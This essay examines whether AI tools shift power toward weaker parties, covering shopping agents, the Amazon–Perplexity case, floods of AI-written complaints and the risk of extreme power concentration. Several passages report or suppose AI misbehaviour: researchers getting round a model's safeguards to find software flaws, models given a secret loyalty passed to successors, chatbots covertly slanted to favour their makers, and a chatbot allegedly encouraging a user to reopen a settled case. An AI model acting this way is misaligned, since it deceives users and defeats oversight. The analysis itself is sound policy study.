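
Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much the quality of an agent matters. In December 2025 the company set up a week-long market for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Its AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the advertising and haggling without checking back with anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

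Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, and only one counted. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so giving Opus to the seller instead of the buyer raised the price by about 25%. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These estimates come only from completed deals, so some of the price gap may come from Opus finding keener trading partners rather than bargaining better with the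 same ones.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on the results, so users probably couldn't make up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also miss a moderate preference for Opus. But participants saw their results from all four markets, a comparison ordinary shoppers would never get.

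An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested LLM agents as both buyers and sellers in simulated sales of consumer products. Some models got significantly better deals for their users than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Project Deal involved real people and belongings, but its participants were volunteers from an AI company who had little reason to be ruthless with their colleagues.

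If the price gaps in Project Deal held elsewhere, a shopper who made 50 purchases a year would gain about $120 by upgrading her agent. A retailer that made a million sales would gain about $2.7 million, so it could afford to keep buying better models, much as insurers and hospitals do to keep up with each other. A weak agent might still be better than none for someone who hates haggling or doesn't know what a fair price is. Project Deal can't test this, because nobody in it bargained for themselves.

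### Amazon against Perplexity

A shopper's agent is useful only if stores allow it. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can search for products and buy them through the user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity that AI agents had to identify themselves and that Comet wasn't allowed in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and in its complaint it accuses Perplexity of releasing an update within 24 hours to get around the barrier.

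Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a 1986 federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering its computers without permission and hiding that an agent was doing the shopping. Perplexity replied that its users were visiting Amazon themselves, with help from software they had chosen. It also accused Amazon of caring more about "serving you ads" than about happy customers, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

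Amazon has a large advertising business to protect if agents do the browsing (PPC Land, *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*). It also has its own shopping assistants, Rufus and Buy For Me, which compete with Comet. These interests give Amazon a reason to exclude even a perfectly safe agent, though its security concerns may still be valid.

In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold a week later and overturned it on 4 August.

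The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

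Amazon argued that Comet might not find shoppers the best product or price, but the court considered Amazon's evidence weak. A better test would be to buy the same items with and without the agent and compare the bills.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. The next day Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. Both moves now rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to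 block agents from Google and OpenAI.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is weaker for an agent that does only what a customer could do by hand. A delivery app puts its own service between the restaurant and the public, whereas Comet's user is logged in to an account she already has. Amazon's argument is stronger if an agent stores passwords or collects account data for its maker. Amazon suspects Muse of both, though Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

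The August ruling therefore gives shoppers limited protection. It covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. A customer who depends on Amazon may give up her agent rather than risk losing her account. The court also left open whether a company would be liable if its own servers contacted Amazon directly or if its agent acted more independently. This gives developers another reason to run agents through the user's own computer, as Buterin recommends for privacy.

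### Making an agent loyal to its user

Meta, Amazon and Perplexity have interests that can conflict with a shopper's. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue that agents controlled by dominant internet companies, or by firms trying to replace them, will probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They propose "agent advocates" that users control. Such agents would require open technical standards, rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors, and public access to computing power and capable models that the platforms don't own.

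A user also needs some assurance that the agent acts in her interest. The law could impose a duty of loyalty on the agent's maker, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Suppose two equally good kettles cost $50 and $60, and the seller of the $60 kettle pays the agent's maker a $6 commission. A loyal agent would still buy the $50 kettle. Users probably couldn't enforce this duty by themselves, since Project Deal's participants didn't notice when they had a worse agent. A regulator could give an agent the same shopping task many times, changing only the commissions, and see whether its choices changed.

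An agent's loyalty to its user won't help if platforms can block the agent. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable because it would make fraud easier to trace, but without a right of access, agents that do so are easier to block. A law could require agents to identify themselves and platforms to let them do anything their users could do by hand, with exceptions for specific security risks.

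The right would also need limits on bulk use. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce concert tickets. The right could let each person's agent buy that person's share of the tickets without protecting a broker with a thousand accounts.

Open standards could settle some of the argument about passwords. A shopper could give an agent a digital key instead of her login details, and the key could let it spend up to $100 but not read her old orders. If the same key and the record of her preferences worked with any agent, she could switch from an agent that served her badly.

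Someone has to pay for an agent that takes no commissions and shows no adverts. If it needs a subscription, people with little money will probably use a free agent that makes its money from sellers. That is a good reason to take seriously Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's call for public access to computing power, though a publicly funded agent would need protection from the government that paid for it. For example, a tenant might reasonably hesitate to tell it about her dispute with a public landlord.

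## When the tools shifted power and when they clogged institutions

A shopper who dislikes one store can send her AI agent to another, but someone with a false debt on her credit report needs one particular company to act. AI helps her much less if that company can ignore her. The eight cases differ in who has to respond, who can force a response, and who else has the tool.

| Case | Obstacle removed | Who must answer, and who can compel them | Handling capacity | Does the stronger side have AI too? | Who controls the tool | Misuse seen |
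|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit complaints | Writing clearly | Company must reply; regulator can sue but has pulled back | Credit bureaus overloaded | Available; mostly form replies so far | Chatbot makers | Bulk filing by credit repair firms |
| Federal lawsuits | Legal drafting | Judge must rule and can order payment | More work per case; pace steady | Yes | Chatbot makers | Invented citations, repeat filings |
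| Insurance appeals | Finding grounds to appeal | Insurer must reconsider; outside reviewer can bind it in a few disputes | Few appeals so far | Yes | A nonprofit, chatbot makers | Little by patients; some hospitals' bills rose |
| Planning objections and comments | Writing in officials' terms | Officials must decide but needn't agree | Limited reading time | Yes | Small firms and their paying clients | Comments in strangers' names |
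| Hiding and identifying people | Hours of detective work | Nobody | No queue | Yes, with better data | AI companies, or users with local models | Innocent people named |
| Fact-checking on X | Hours of checking | Nobody | Volunteers' time | Yes, and it owns the platform | Musk's companies | Slanted instructions |
| AI mediators | Paying an organiser | Usually nobody | Participants' time | Often runs the process | Host government, model maker | None documented |
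| Bargaining and shopping agents | Haggling, searching | Seller can refuse | No queue | Yes, often a better one | Agent makers; stores can block it | Disputed claims of disguised agents |

The best evidence of a gain for the weaker side is that AI-written credit complaints won relief more often than others. Comparing these complaints with the other cases suggests that such help becomes a real check on power when four conditions hold: someone has a duty to answer, someone else can enforce a proper answer, the institution has the capacity to consider the claim, and the tool serves its user's interests. Each condition has supporting evidence and at least one exception.

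### Duties, penalties and loyal tools

A duty to answer stops the stronger party from ignoring a demand. Companies had a deadline for replying to credit complaints, whereas Warren County's leaders could choose which of their residents' ideas to adopt. But a reply can be empty, as many of the credit bureaus' near-identical letters were.

The duty also makes a flood more harmful, because an office that can discard letters is much harder to clog. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* collected 84 cases, across 11 jurisdictions, in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in the number or complexity of requests to AI. The more serious cases included surges in German social court cases and Dutch objections to property valuations. In such services, a successful submission is worth money to the person who sends it or obliges officials to do more work.

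Enforcement probably matters more than the duty itself. Equifax, which was under a binding order, kept granting relief while Experian's rate of relief fell below 1%, though one company's record isn't proof. The penalty has to exceed what the company saves by refusing, but an insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it already owed. A drawback of enforcement is that it also gives force to weak claims.

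A tool's loyalty to its users matters most when they can't check its work. Few readers could tell that Grok's instructions had changed, and people with weaker bargaining agents rated their deals as highly as everyone else did. But a person can check a complaint letter by reading it before she sends it. Many people seem to have won relief with general chatbots whose makers owed them no special duty.

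A tool that serves its user's interests also has to give unwelcome advice sometimes, but ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Graciela Dela Torre to reopen a case she had already settled. The makers' own interests are another problem. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* points out that AI companies profit from an arms race whichever side is ahead. A company that sells drafting tools to both tenants and landlords has little reason to want fewer disputes.

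All four conditions can also hold for the stronger side, as they do for debt buyers. When a debt buyer sues, the court has to deal with the claim and can enforce payment. A default judgment takes little of a judge's time, and the software serves the company that bought it. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, the law professor Arbel reports that the trouble of suing has deterred debt buyers from filing claims below $500, and often below $1,000. That protection is weakening. In The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom explains that technology lets debt buyers analyse large batches of overdue accounts and profit from smaller balances. The four conditions therefore strengthen a demand whoever makes it, and they favour the weaker side only when that side is making the demand.

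They also fit some of the cases badly:

- A disguise protects someone best when the watcher gets no answer at all, so privacy tools don't need anyone to have a duty to respond.
- A Community Note can embarrass a powerful author who owes nobody a reply.
- Households that switch broadband supplier together can punish a company without help from a regulator.
- An AI mediator has no claim to press until the group agrees on one.
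- Planning disputes may not have a clear weaker side, since a developer, the neighbours and the people who need homes are each strong in different ways.

The conditions apply best to complaints, lawsuits and appeals, where one party wants a decision from another. In these cases, AI itself strains capacity more than it strains the other conditions.

### The arithmetic of clogging

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office can examine 1,000 claims a month. Before AI, it receives 1,000, of which 600 are sound, and examines them all. Drafting tools then raise the total to 6,000, of which 900 are sound. The tools have brought in 300 more people with sound claims, but if the office picks 1,000 claims at random, it examines only about 150 sound ones. The chance that a sound claim is examined has fallen from 100% to one in six.

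Now suppose the office uses AI to filter the claims, and the filter passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The office then receives 720 sound claims and 510 unsound ones, for a total of 1,230. It can examine only 1,000 of them, including about 585 sound ones. That is nearly as many sound claims as it used to examine, but 900 people now deserve a hearing instead of 600.

AI can also help the examiners. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) describes a project in which the Los Angeles Superior Court uses AI to help review debt claims. Pew reports that in preliminary evaluations, people reviewing claims with AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than people without it. If the imaginary office saved as much time, it could examine about 1,500 claims a month.

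| What the office does | Claims that reach examiners | Claims it can examine | Sound claims examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Picks at random | 6,000 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Picks at random, with AI help for examiners | 6,000 | 1,500 | 225 |
| Filters | 1,230 | 1,000 | 585 |
| Filters, with AI help for examiners | 1,230 | 1,500 | 720 |

Speeding up examiners achieves little by itself because most of the claims they read are unsound. With the filter as well, they can examine every claim it passes, and the only sound claims left unexamined are the 180 it rejected. This is a strong argument for giving AI to institutions as well as to claimants.

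These numbers are based on a fixed number of claims, but people will react to the filter. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models this for academic journals, where people submit a paper if the expected value of reaching a human reviewer exceeds what it takes to produce the paper. In the model, AI shortens the wait only if its contribution to capacity and screening outweighs the extra work from papers submitted because writing is easier. In the imaginary office, a good filter could deter half of the people with unsound claims. Then only 975 claims would get through, and even the original staff could examine all 720 sound ones. But people could also test their drafts against a similar AI until they pass. If 30% of unsound claims got through instead of 10%, the original staff would examine only 320 sound ones.

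In practice, institutions have had less trouble keeping up than the example suggests. US federal courts closed self-represented cases about as quickly as before, and *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* found that the strain so far was mostly moderate. However, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded institutions keep approving and rejecting cases at the usual rate while examining them less. Arbel cites a study in which appeals courts that received more administrative cases gave civil appeals lighter scrutiny.

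An institution can also be short of capacity by choice. TransUnion could have hired more people to investigate disputes, whereas only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Published backlogs don't reliably show how serious a shortage is, because an institution can change what it counts. In June 2026 the CFPB decided to include only complaints that had waited more than 30 days in its backlog. Excluding new complaints is reasonable, but the change makes the backlog look smaller even if nobody gets an answer sooner.

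### The sound claims that a filter rejects

A filter that passes 80% of sound claims can still reject most of those written without help. Suppose that 200 of the 900 sound claims come from people who wrote without help, and that the filter passes 45% of these and 90% of the other 700. It passes 720 sound claims in total, but 110 of the 180 it wrongly rejects come from people who had no help, so the office has brought back the obstacle that drafting tools were supposed to remove.

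An AI detector would be a particularly bad filter. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which widely used detectors labelled more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Detectors also don't test whether a claim is sound, and a chatbot may have written a sound one.

A filter that relies on an LLM can also miss errors that the LLM itself tends to make. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models the market for academic papers, notes that papers written with the same AI share its errors, and that AI reviewers that look for agreement can make this worse by removing the evidence against those errors. Similarly, if a complainant's chatbot and the office's filter use the same model, both may accept the same invented regulation. The filter should therefore check claims against records and the text of the law instead of judging how convincing they sound.

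An office could look for its mistakes by examining a random sample of rejected claims. In the example, it rejects 4,770 claims, of which fewer than 4% are sound. If it spent 100 of its 1,000 monthly examinations on these, it would find about four sound claims and examine about 59 fewer sound claims from the filtered pile. This is a poor way to help people with sound claims, but the office has few other ways to find out how often the filter rejects them, and a smaller sample would displace fewer of them.

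Letting people appeal the filter's rejections would save more of the sound claims, but people can use a chatbot to write the appeal too. If everyone appealed, the office would be back to handling all 4,770 claims. It would do better to explain each rejection in a way that helps honest people more than others, for example by asking for a document that someone with a sound claim probably has.

All this assumes that the office wants to find sound claims, but a credit bureau or an insurer may save money by wrongly rejecting them. TransUnion, for example, turned away Rebecca Sheppard's well-documented dispute. A company in that position shouldn't be the only one to set the filter or measure its errors. A regulator could require it to give an independent reviewer a random sample of rejected claims each month.

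The Los Angeles project is more promising because the court doesn't profit from the result and the project checks claims made by the stronger side. California, Connecticut and Minnesota require debt collectors to document their claims, but Pew reports that courts there may not examine the documents thoroughly and may be granting claims without merit. Institutional AI could protect people here even if they never wrote to the court.

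### What institutions have tried

Governments had explicitly responded to 56% of the 84 surges documented in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made submitting harder in 14, and made small changes to the service in 13. The dataset includes only surges that somebody publicly blamed on AI, so these shares may not hold for government in general.

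Adding obstacles is the quickest response. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses during a consultation on its energy plan. According to the study, such measures are likely to stop most floods of submissions but disadvantage poorer people and those less comfortable with technology. A better-targeted Dutch reform stopped companies from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, while leaving homeowners free to object themselves.

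Arbel calls adjustments like these "legal thermostats", because courts and legislatures turn them up when too many cases arrive. In 2007 and 2009 the US Supreme Court began requiring federal complaints to state a plausible case, partly to spare defendants the cost of exchanging evidence. According to research Arbel cites, this mainly affected filings by people without lawyers. AI now makes it easy to write a plausible complaint for a weak case, so judges may keep raising the standard. People who have just gained access to the courts could then have fewer rights to enforce there.

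Arbel would prefer to give judges AI that summarises filings and answers questions about them, but leave decisions to the judges. More money alone is unlikely to be enough, since moving the entire US civil legal aid budget of about $2.7 billion to the federal courts would increase their funding by less than a third.

Schneier (2026) offers the most general remedies in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, an essay written with Nathan Sanders. Its first example is the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 after a flood of AI-written stories and later reopened with its own method of sorting them. Schneier and Sanders doubt that anyone can keep telling human and machine writing apart. They recommend AI tools that help institutions cope and limits on fraud, and they want honest writers to keep the kind of help that the rich have always been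 able to buy.

Limits on fraud would have helped most in California, where some comments on the clean-air rule carried the names of people who hadn't sent them. They would do less about Donald Sauve, who filed his 50 documents under his own name, or about a company that recruits real people to send its message. In the imaginary office, most of the 5,100 unsound claims could come from people who believe they are right.

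Schneier and Sanders suggest that publishers that want only human writing accept work from authors they trust. *AI-Augmented Research* predicts that when writing takes almost no effort, readers will use a paper only if its author's reputation is above a certain level. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) warns that requiring newcomers to get an endorsement can reduce abuse but also shut out independent scholars. Relying on reputation may suit a magazine, but it would be a bad rule for a complaints office. A tenant with a broken boiler has no reputation at the housing court, whereas her landlord's lawyer may be there every week.

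In October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) argues that a quota both reduces the number of papers and encourages authors to send their best ones, because authors usually know which those are and can't trade their limit. A similar limit of two legal claims a month wouldn't affect most tenants, but it would make a debt buyer choose its strongest cases.

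A court probably couldn't refuse a company's third valid claim, but it could charge a higher fee for each additional claim or examine bulk filers' documents more closely. Either rule would need reliable identity checks, because a credit repair firm can file every complaint in a different customer's name.

### Disorder and disruption

A flood of claims sometimes mainly harms a company that could previously ignore valid ones, although people who want to restrict these tools usually say it harms everyone. Disorder is harm that spreads beyond the parties to a dispute, such as longer waits for everyone with a valid claim. Disruption is the burden on a stronger party of meeting valid demands it could previously avoid. If an office could examine every claim properly within a day, the queue would disappear, but a credit bureau would still have to correct its false records.

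The imaginary office receives 5,000 more claims a month than it did before AI. Only 300 are sound, and these disrupt whoever has to pay them, while the other 4,700 cause the disorder. A company that receives all 5,000 may well call the whole increase abuse, and a high fee might deter the sound claims along with the rest.

Stronger parties can have a fair complaint too. An employer that has to pay lawyers to fight a baseless claim is harmed, even if it can easily afford the expense. Some of the worst harm falls on people with little power, such as the gun shop owner whom X users mistook for an ICE officer. More institutional capacity wouldn't have helped him, because no institution was involved.

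ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* quotes Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, who dealt with Sauve's filings, calling the rise in AI-assisted cases "an existential threat to the federal courts". His warning deserves more weight than the same complaint from a defendant, because a judge doesn't lose money when a plaintiff wins. Still, the courts' steady pace suggests that the worst hasn't happened yet. Lawyers for large companies have a more direct interest in these cases. Strom reports a 69% jump in federal fair housing suits by people without lawyers. If most of those suits are sound, they count as disruption, and landlords could avoid them by obeying the law.

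Georgetown Law's objection to calling people who file cases with chatbots a burden on the courts is fair, but their filings still add to delays. A tenant waits longer for a hearing when more cases are ahead of hers, whether they were filed by a debt buyer or by another tenant using a chatbot.

The credit bureaus are the hardest case to judge, because the tools probably did a lot to shift power and a lot to clog the complaint system. ProPublica reports that Experian told the CFPB that the vast majority of recent complaints were illegitimate, and argued that it shouldn't have to respond to individual complaints at all. That would let it ignore valid complaints as well as illegitimate ones. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* argues that the CFPB's new notices make people agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements"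 before they can complain. Neither side has shown what share of the rejected complaints were sound. The CFPB could estimate that share to within about four percentage points by having independent examiners check the evidence in 600 of them chosen at random.

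## Whether everyday tools reach the largest concentrations of power

Most tools that help people challenge a credit bureau or an insurer depend on a regulator or a court that can force the company to answer properly. In the extreme case there may be no such authority, because a small group has used AI to take control of the government or has become so rich that the government can't restrain it.

### How a small group could take control

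80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Today, even the most powerful people need many others to carry out their plans. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Workers and soldiers can refuse to take part in a plan they find abhorrent. If AI systems could do all this work, a small group would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

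One danger is an outright power grab. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him instead of the law. The chief executive of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which each generation would pass on to the next, and then sell them to governments and armies.

Wealth could also concentrate power without a coup. If AI takes over AI research, a company with a small lead might improve its models so fast that nobody could catch up. It could then earn trillions of dollars a year, and a government that relied on it for revenue would have little reason to oppose it.

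People might also lose track of what is happening because events move too fast, companies hide their work, or AI advisers favour their makers. In the profile's fictional scenario, two AI companies want a merger that would give them 60% of the computing used for AI in the US. When citizens ask about it, their chatbots, most of them made by the two companies, argue that the merger is good for the country. Swaying people this way may be hard, since the covertly slanted chatbot barely moved voters' views on basic income, but future models may be more persuasive.

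Hadshar expects these dangers to reinforce each other, but only if AI becomes much more capable. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving now, power would probably become only moderately concentrated, within the range seen in history. Evidence about today's complaint letters therefore can't show whether similar tools would help if power became extremely concentrated.

### The case for a better-informed public

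In April 2026, Hadshar argued in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* for tools that improve public understanding, mainly Forethought's designs for checking claims and helping people coordinate. Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately made only the optimistic case.

The argument starts from history, in which control of information has often helped people carry out coups. Hadshar cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees a coup as a coordination game in which each officer wants to be on the side the others will join. Suppose an officer would gain 1 by joining a successful coup, lose 4 by joining a failed one, and neither gain nor lose by staying out. He should join only if he thinks the coup's chance of success is above 80%. If the plotters seize the television station and announce that the capital has fallen, he may raise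 his estimate from 30% to 90% and join them. If enough officers do the same, the capital will fall. A reliable report that only one battalion has moved could stop the coup by keeping the officers' estimates low.

Elected leaders can also dismantle a democracy from within. Hadshar takes four ways this happens from research by Riedl and colleagues, and argues that a public that understood its own interests would block some of them:

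| Route | Examples | What an informed public could do |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Deny it a majority |
| A populist president appeals to voters over other institutions | Venezuela | Vote against the president's plan |
| An executive seizes power while opponents are weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Organise beforehand, if people see it coming |
| Elites collude while parties and civil society are weak | Indonesia, Guatemala | Little without stronger organisations |

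Courts and legislatures also respond to public opinion. If people could see that an executive order was an attempt to gain power, judges would be more likely to stand up to it. If voters understood why they needed a better-funded Congress, Congress would be more likely to vote itself the money.

When such tools are needed depends on what an aspiring autocrat attacks first. Some of the research Hadshar cites finds that freedom of expression and civil society usually come under attack first, so fact-checking tools would need to be in wide use before then. But the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe leaders who begin by capturing the courts and police. In that case, journalists may still be free to report an abuse after the courts have lost the independence to stop it.

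Hadshar doesn't think everyone has to use the tools. A few journalists could use AI to search public records for signs of a power grab, and lawyers and economists who advise governments could use it to trace doubtful claims to their source. Relying on a small number of users makes the plan more practical, but it first strengthens people who already have influence. The tenant with the broken heating would benefit only if they used that influence to help her.

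Another advantage is that developers can start building these tools without waiting for a new law. Hadshar also argues that the tools would make the defence more varied, since most other proposals depend on governments or AI companies adopting good policies. But the tools still partly depend on those companies. If a fact-checker runs on a model that secretly favours its maker, the fact-checker could share the bias it is meant to expose.

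### When people understand but have no leverage

Hadshar concedes in a note that an executive with overwhelming power could ignore an informed public and present its takeover as a fait accompli, but replies that people should have foreseen this and organised to prevent it. That requires them to act while they can still make the executive listen.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments currently have a selfish reason to educate people and keep them healthy, because productive workers pay taxes. Some states that live off oil or diamonds lack this reason and treat their people badly, which economists call the resource curse. They expect AI that replaces workers to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, because those whose income comes from AI gain little by investing in people.

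Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from people's work and 10% from AI companies. A general strike by a third of workers would cost it 30% of its revenue, so it would do better to grant a demand that costs 8%. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it only about 3%, and it could refuse the demand even if the public understood the situation equally well.

The same change would weaken the case for informing soldiers. An officer who doubts that a coup will succeed can refuse to join, but his refusal doesn't matter if the plotters control enough drones to act without him.

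Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse, since it has a lot of oil and remains a democracy. One explanation is that its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which is encouraging for other democracies. But Hadshar points out that Norway also depends less on oil. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the share matters most, a democracy that got nearly all its revenue from AI would be in more danger than Norway was.

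Political rights don't depend only on work. Retired and unemployed people can vote, and it would be extremely hard to take the vote away from everyone who lost a job to AI. Hadshar accepts this but fears that elections could continue without deciding much. Parties might use biased AI to choose their candidates, who would compete to offer the most generous handouts while a few rich people set foreign policy. Voters might know this and accept it because they were getting richer, in which case better information wouldn't help much.

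Everyday tools have the best chance of preventing extreme concentration of power while people's work is still valuable. During that time, a union that uses an AI mediator to agree on its demands can strike over them, and voters can pass laws about who controls military AI. If the tools arrive after people have lost that leverage, they may help people describe their situation accurately but not change it.

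### Nineteen days without Fable 5

People also depend on whoever provides the tools, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off a provider's users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations working on cybersecurity. Three days later, the government banned foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone.

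The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model from Project Deal.

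The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the ban was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The government still gained a safeguard, because Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding requests more often.

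Very few people would have lost help with a letter or an appeal, because the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models and other companies' chatbots still worked. The episode matters more as a precedent, because a single order from the executive branch took a model away from users around the world, including people with no connection to the security problem.

The action against Mythos also changed how other companies behaved. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a power like this, but it objects to using the power in secret, without clear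 rules or court review. For example, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for releasing advanced models but didn't publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. In June, Lawfare had reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so the lack of such plans made it harder to rule out a motive besides safety.

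### How much protection open and cheap models give

A government can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Someone with one on a laptop could have kept drafting complaints in June whatever happened to the companies. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most capable AI, which makes them good enough for most disputes with a landlord. But governments can still limit future models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work at the right "chokepoints" even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

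A lag of a few months also matters more if AI improves faster. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the best AI. If AI doubles in strength every year, the best model is about 1.4 times as strong as the open ones, but if it doubles every month, the best model is 64 times as strong. Open models could therefore help a great deal in ordinary disputes but very little during the runaway progress that Hadshar fears.

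Falling prices offer another kind of protection. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance becomes available. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

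Cheaper AI helps the weaker side most with tasks where extra computing soon stops improving the result. Suppose a tenant needs $50 worth of AI to write a good legal complaint but can spend only $10. A year later the same work costs less than $4, so she can afford it. Her landlord could already afford it and gains little from a second complaint, so the tenant's position improves relative to the landlord's.

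Other contests have no such limit. If the landlord spends $1,000 on AI to monitor tenants or lobby the city, and the tenant spends $10 on AI to resist, falling prices let both buy 13 times as much, but the landlord still has 100 times as much as the tenant. Surveillance, persuasion and AI research are probably closer to this kind of contest, and they matter most in the extreme case.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a million people had each spent $100 on AI that quarter, together they would have spent about 1% as much. This comparison overstates Anthropic's own advantage because some of its computing serves customers, but the gap is still very large.

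The differences between ordinary users are small compared with that gap. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing as a typical user. OpenAI presents this as evidence that most people aren't getting the full benefit of AI. That may be true, but the figure doesn't measure what people gain from using AI. OpenAI also sells computing, so it has an interest in people using more.

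Low prices don't necessarily free people from large providers either. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, considers open models less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because those companies' models also get cheaper at any given level of performance. Most people may therefore stay with a big company's chatbot even when they could run an open model themselves. Open models could still protect them as a fallback, because a company that slants its answers or refuses certain users would risk losing customers.

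### What prioritising would add

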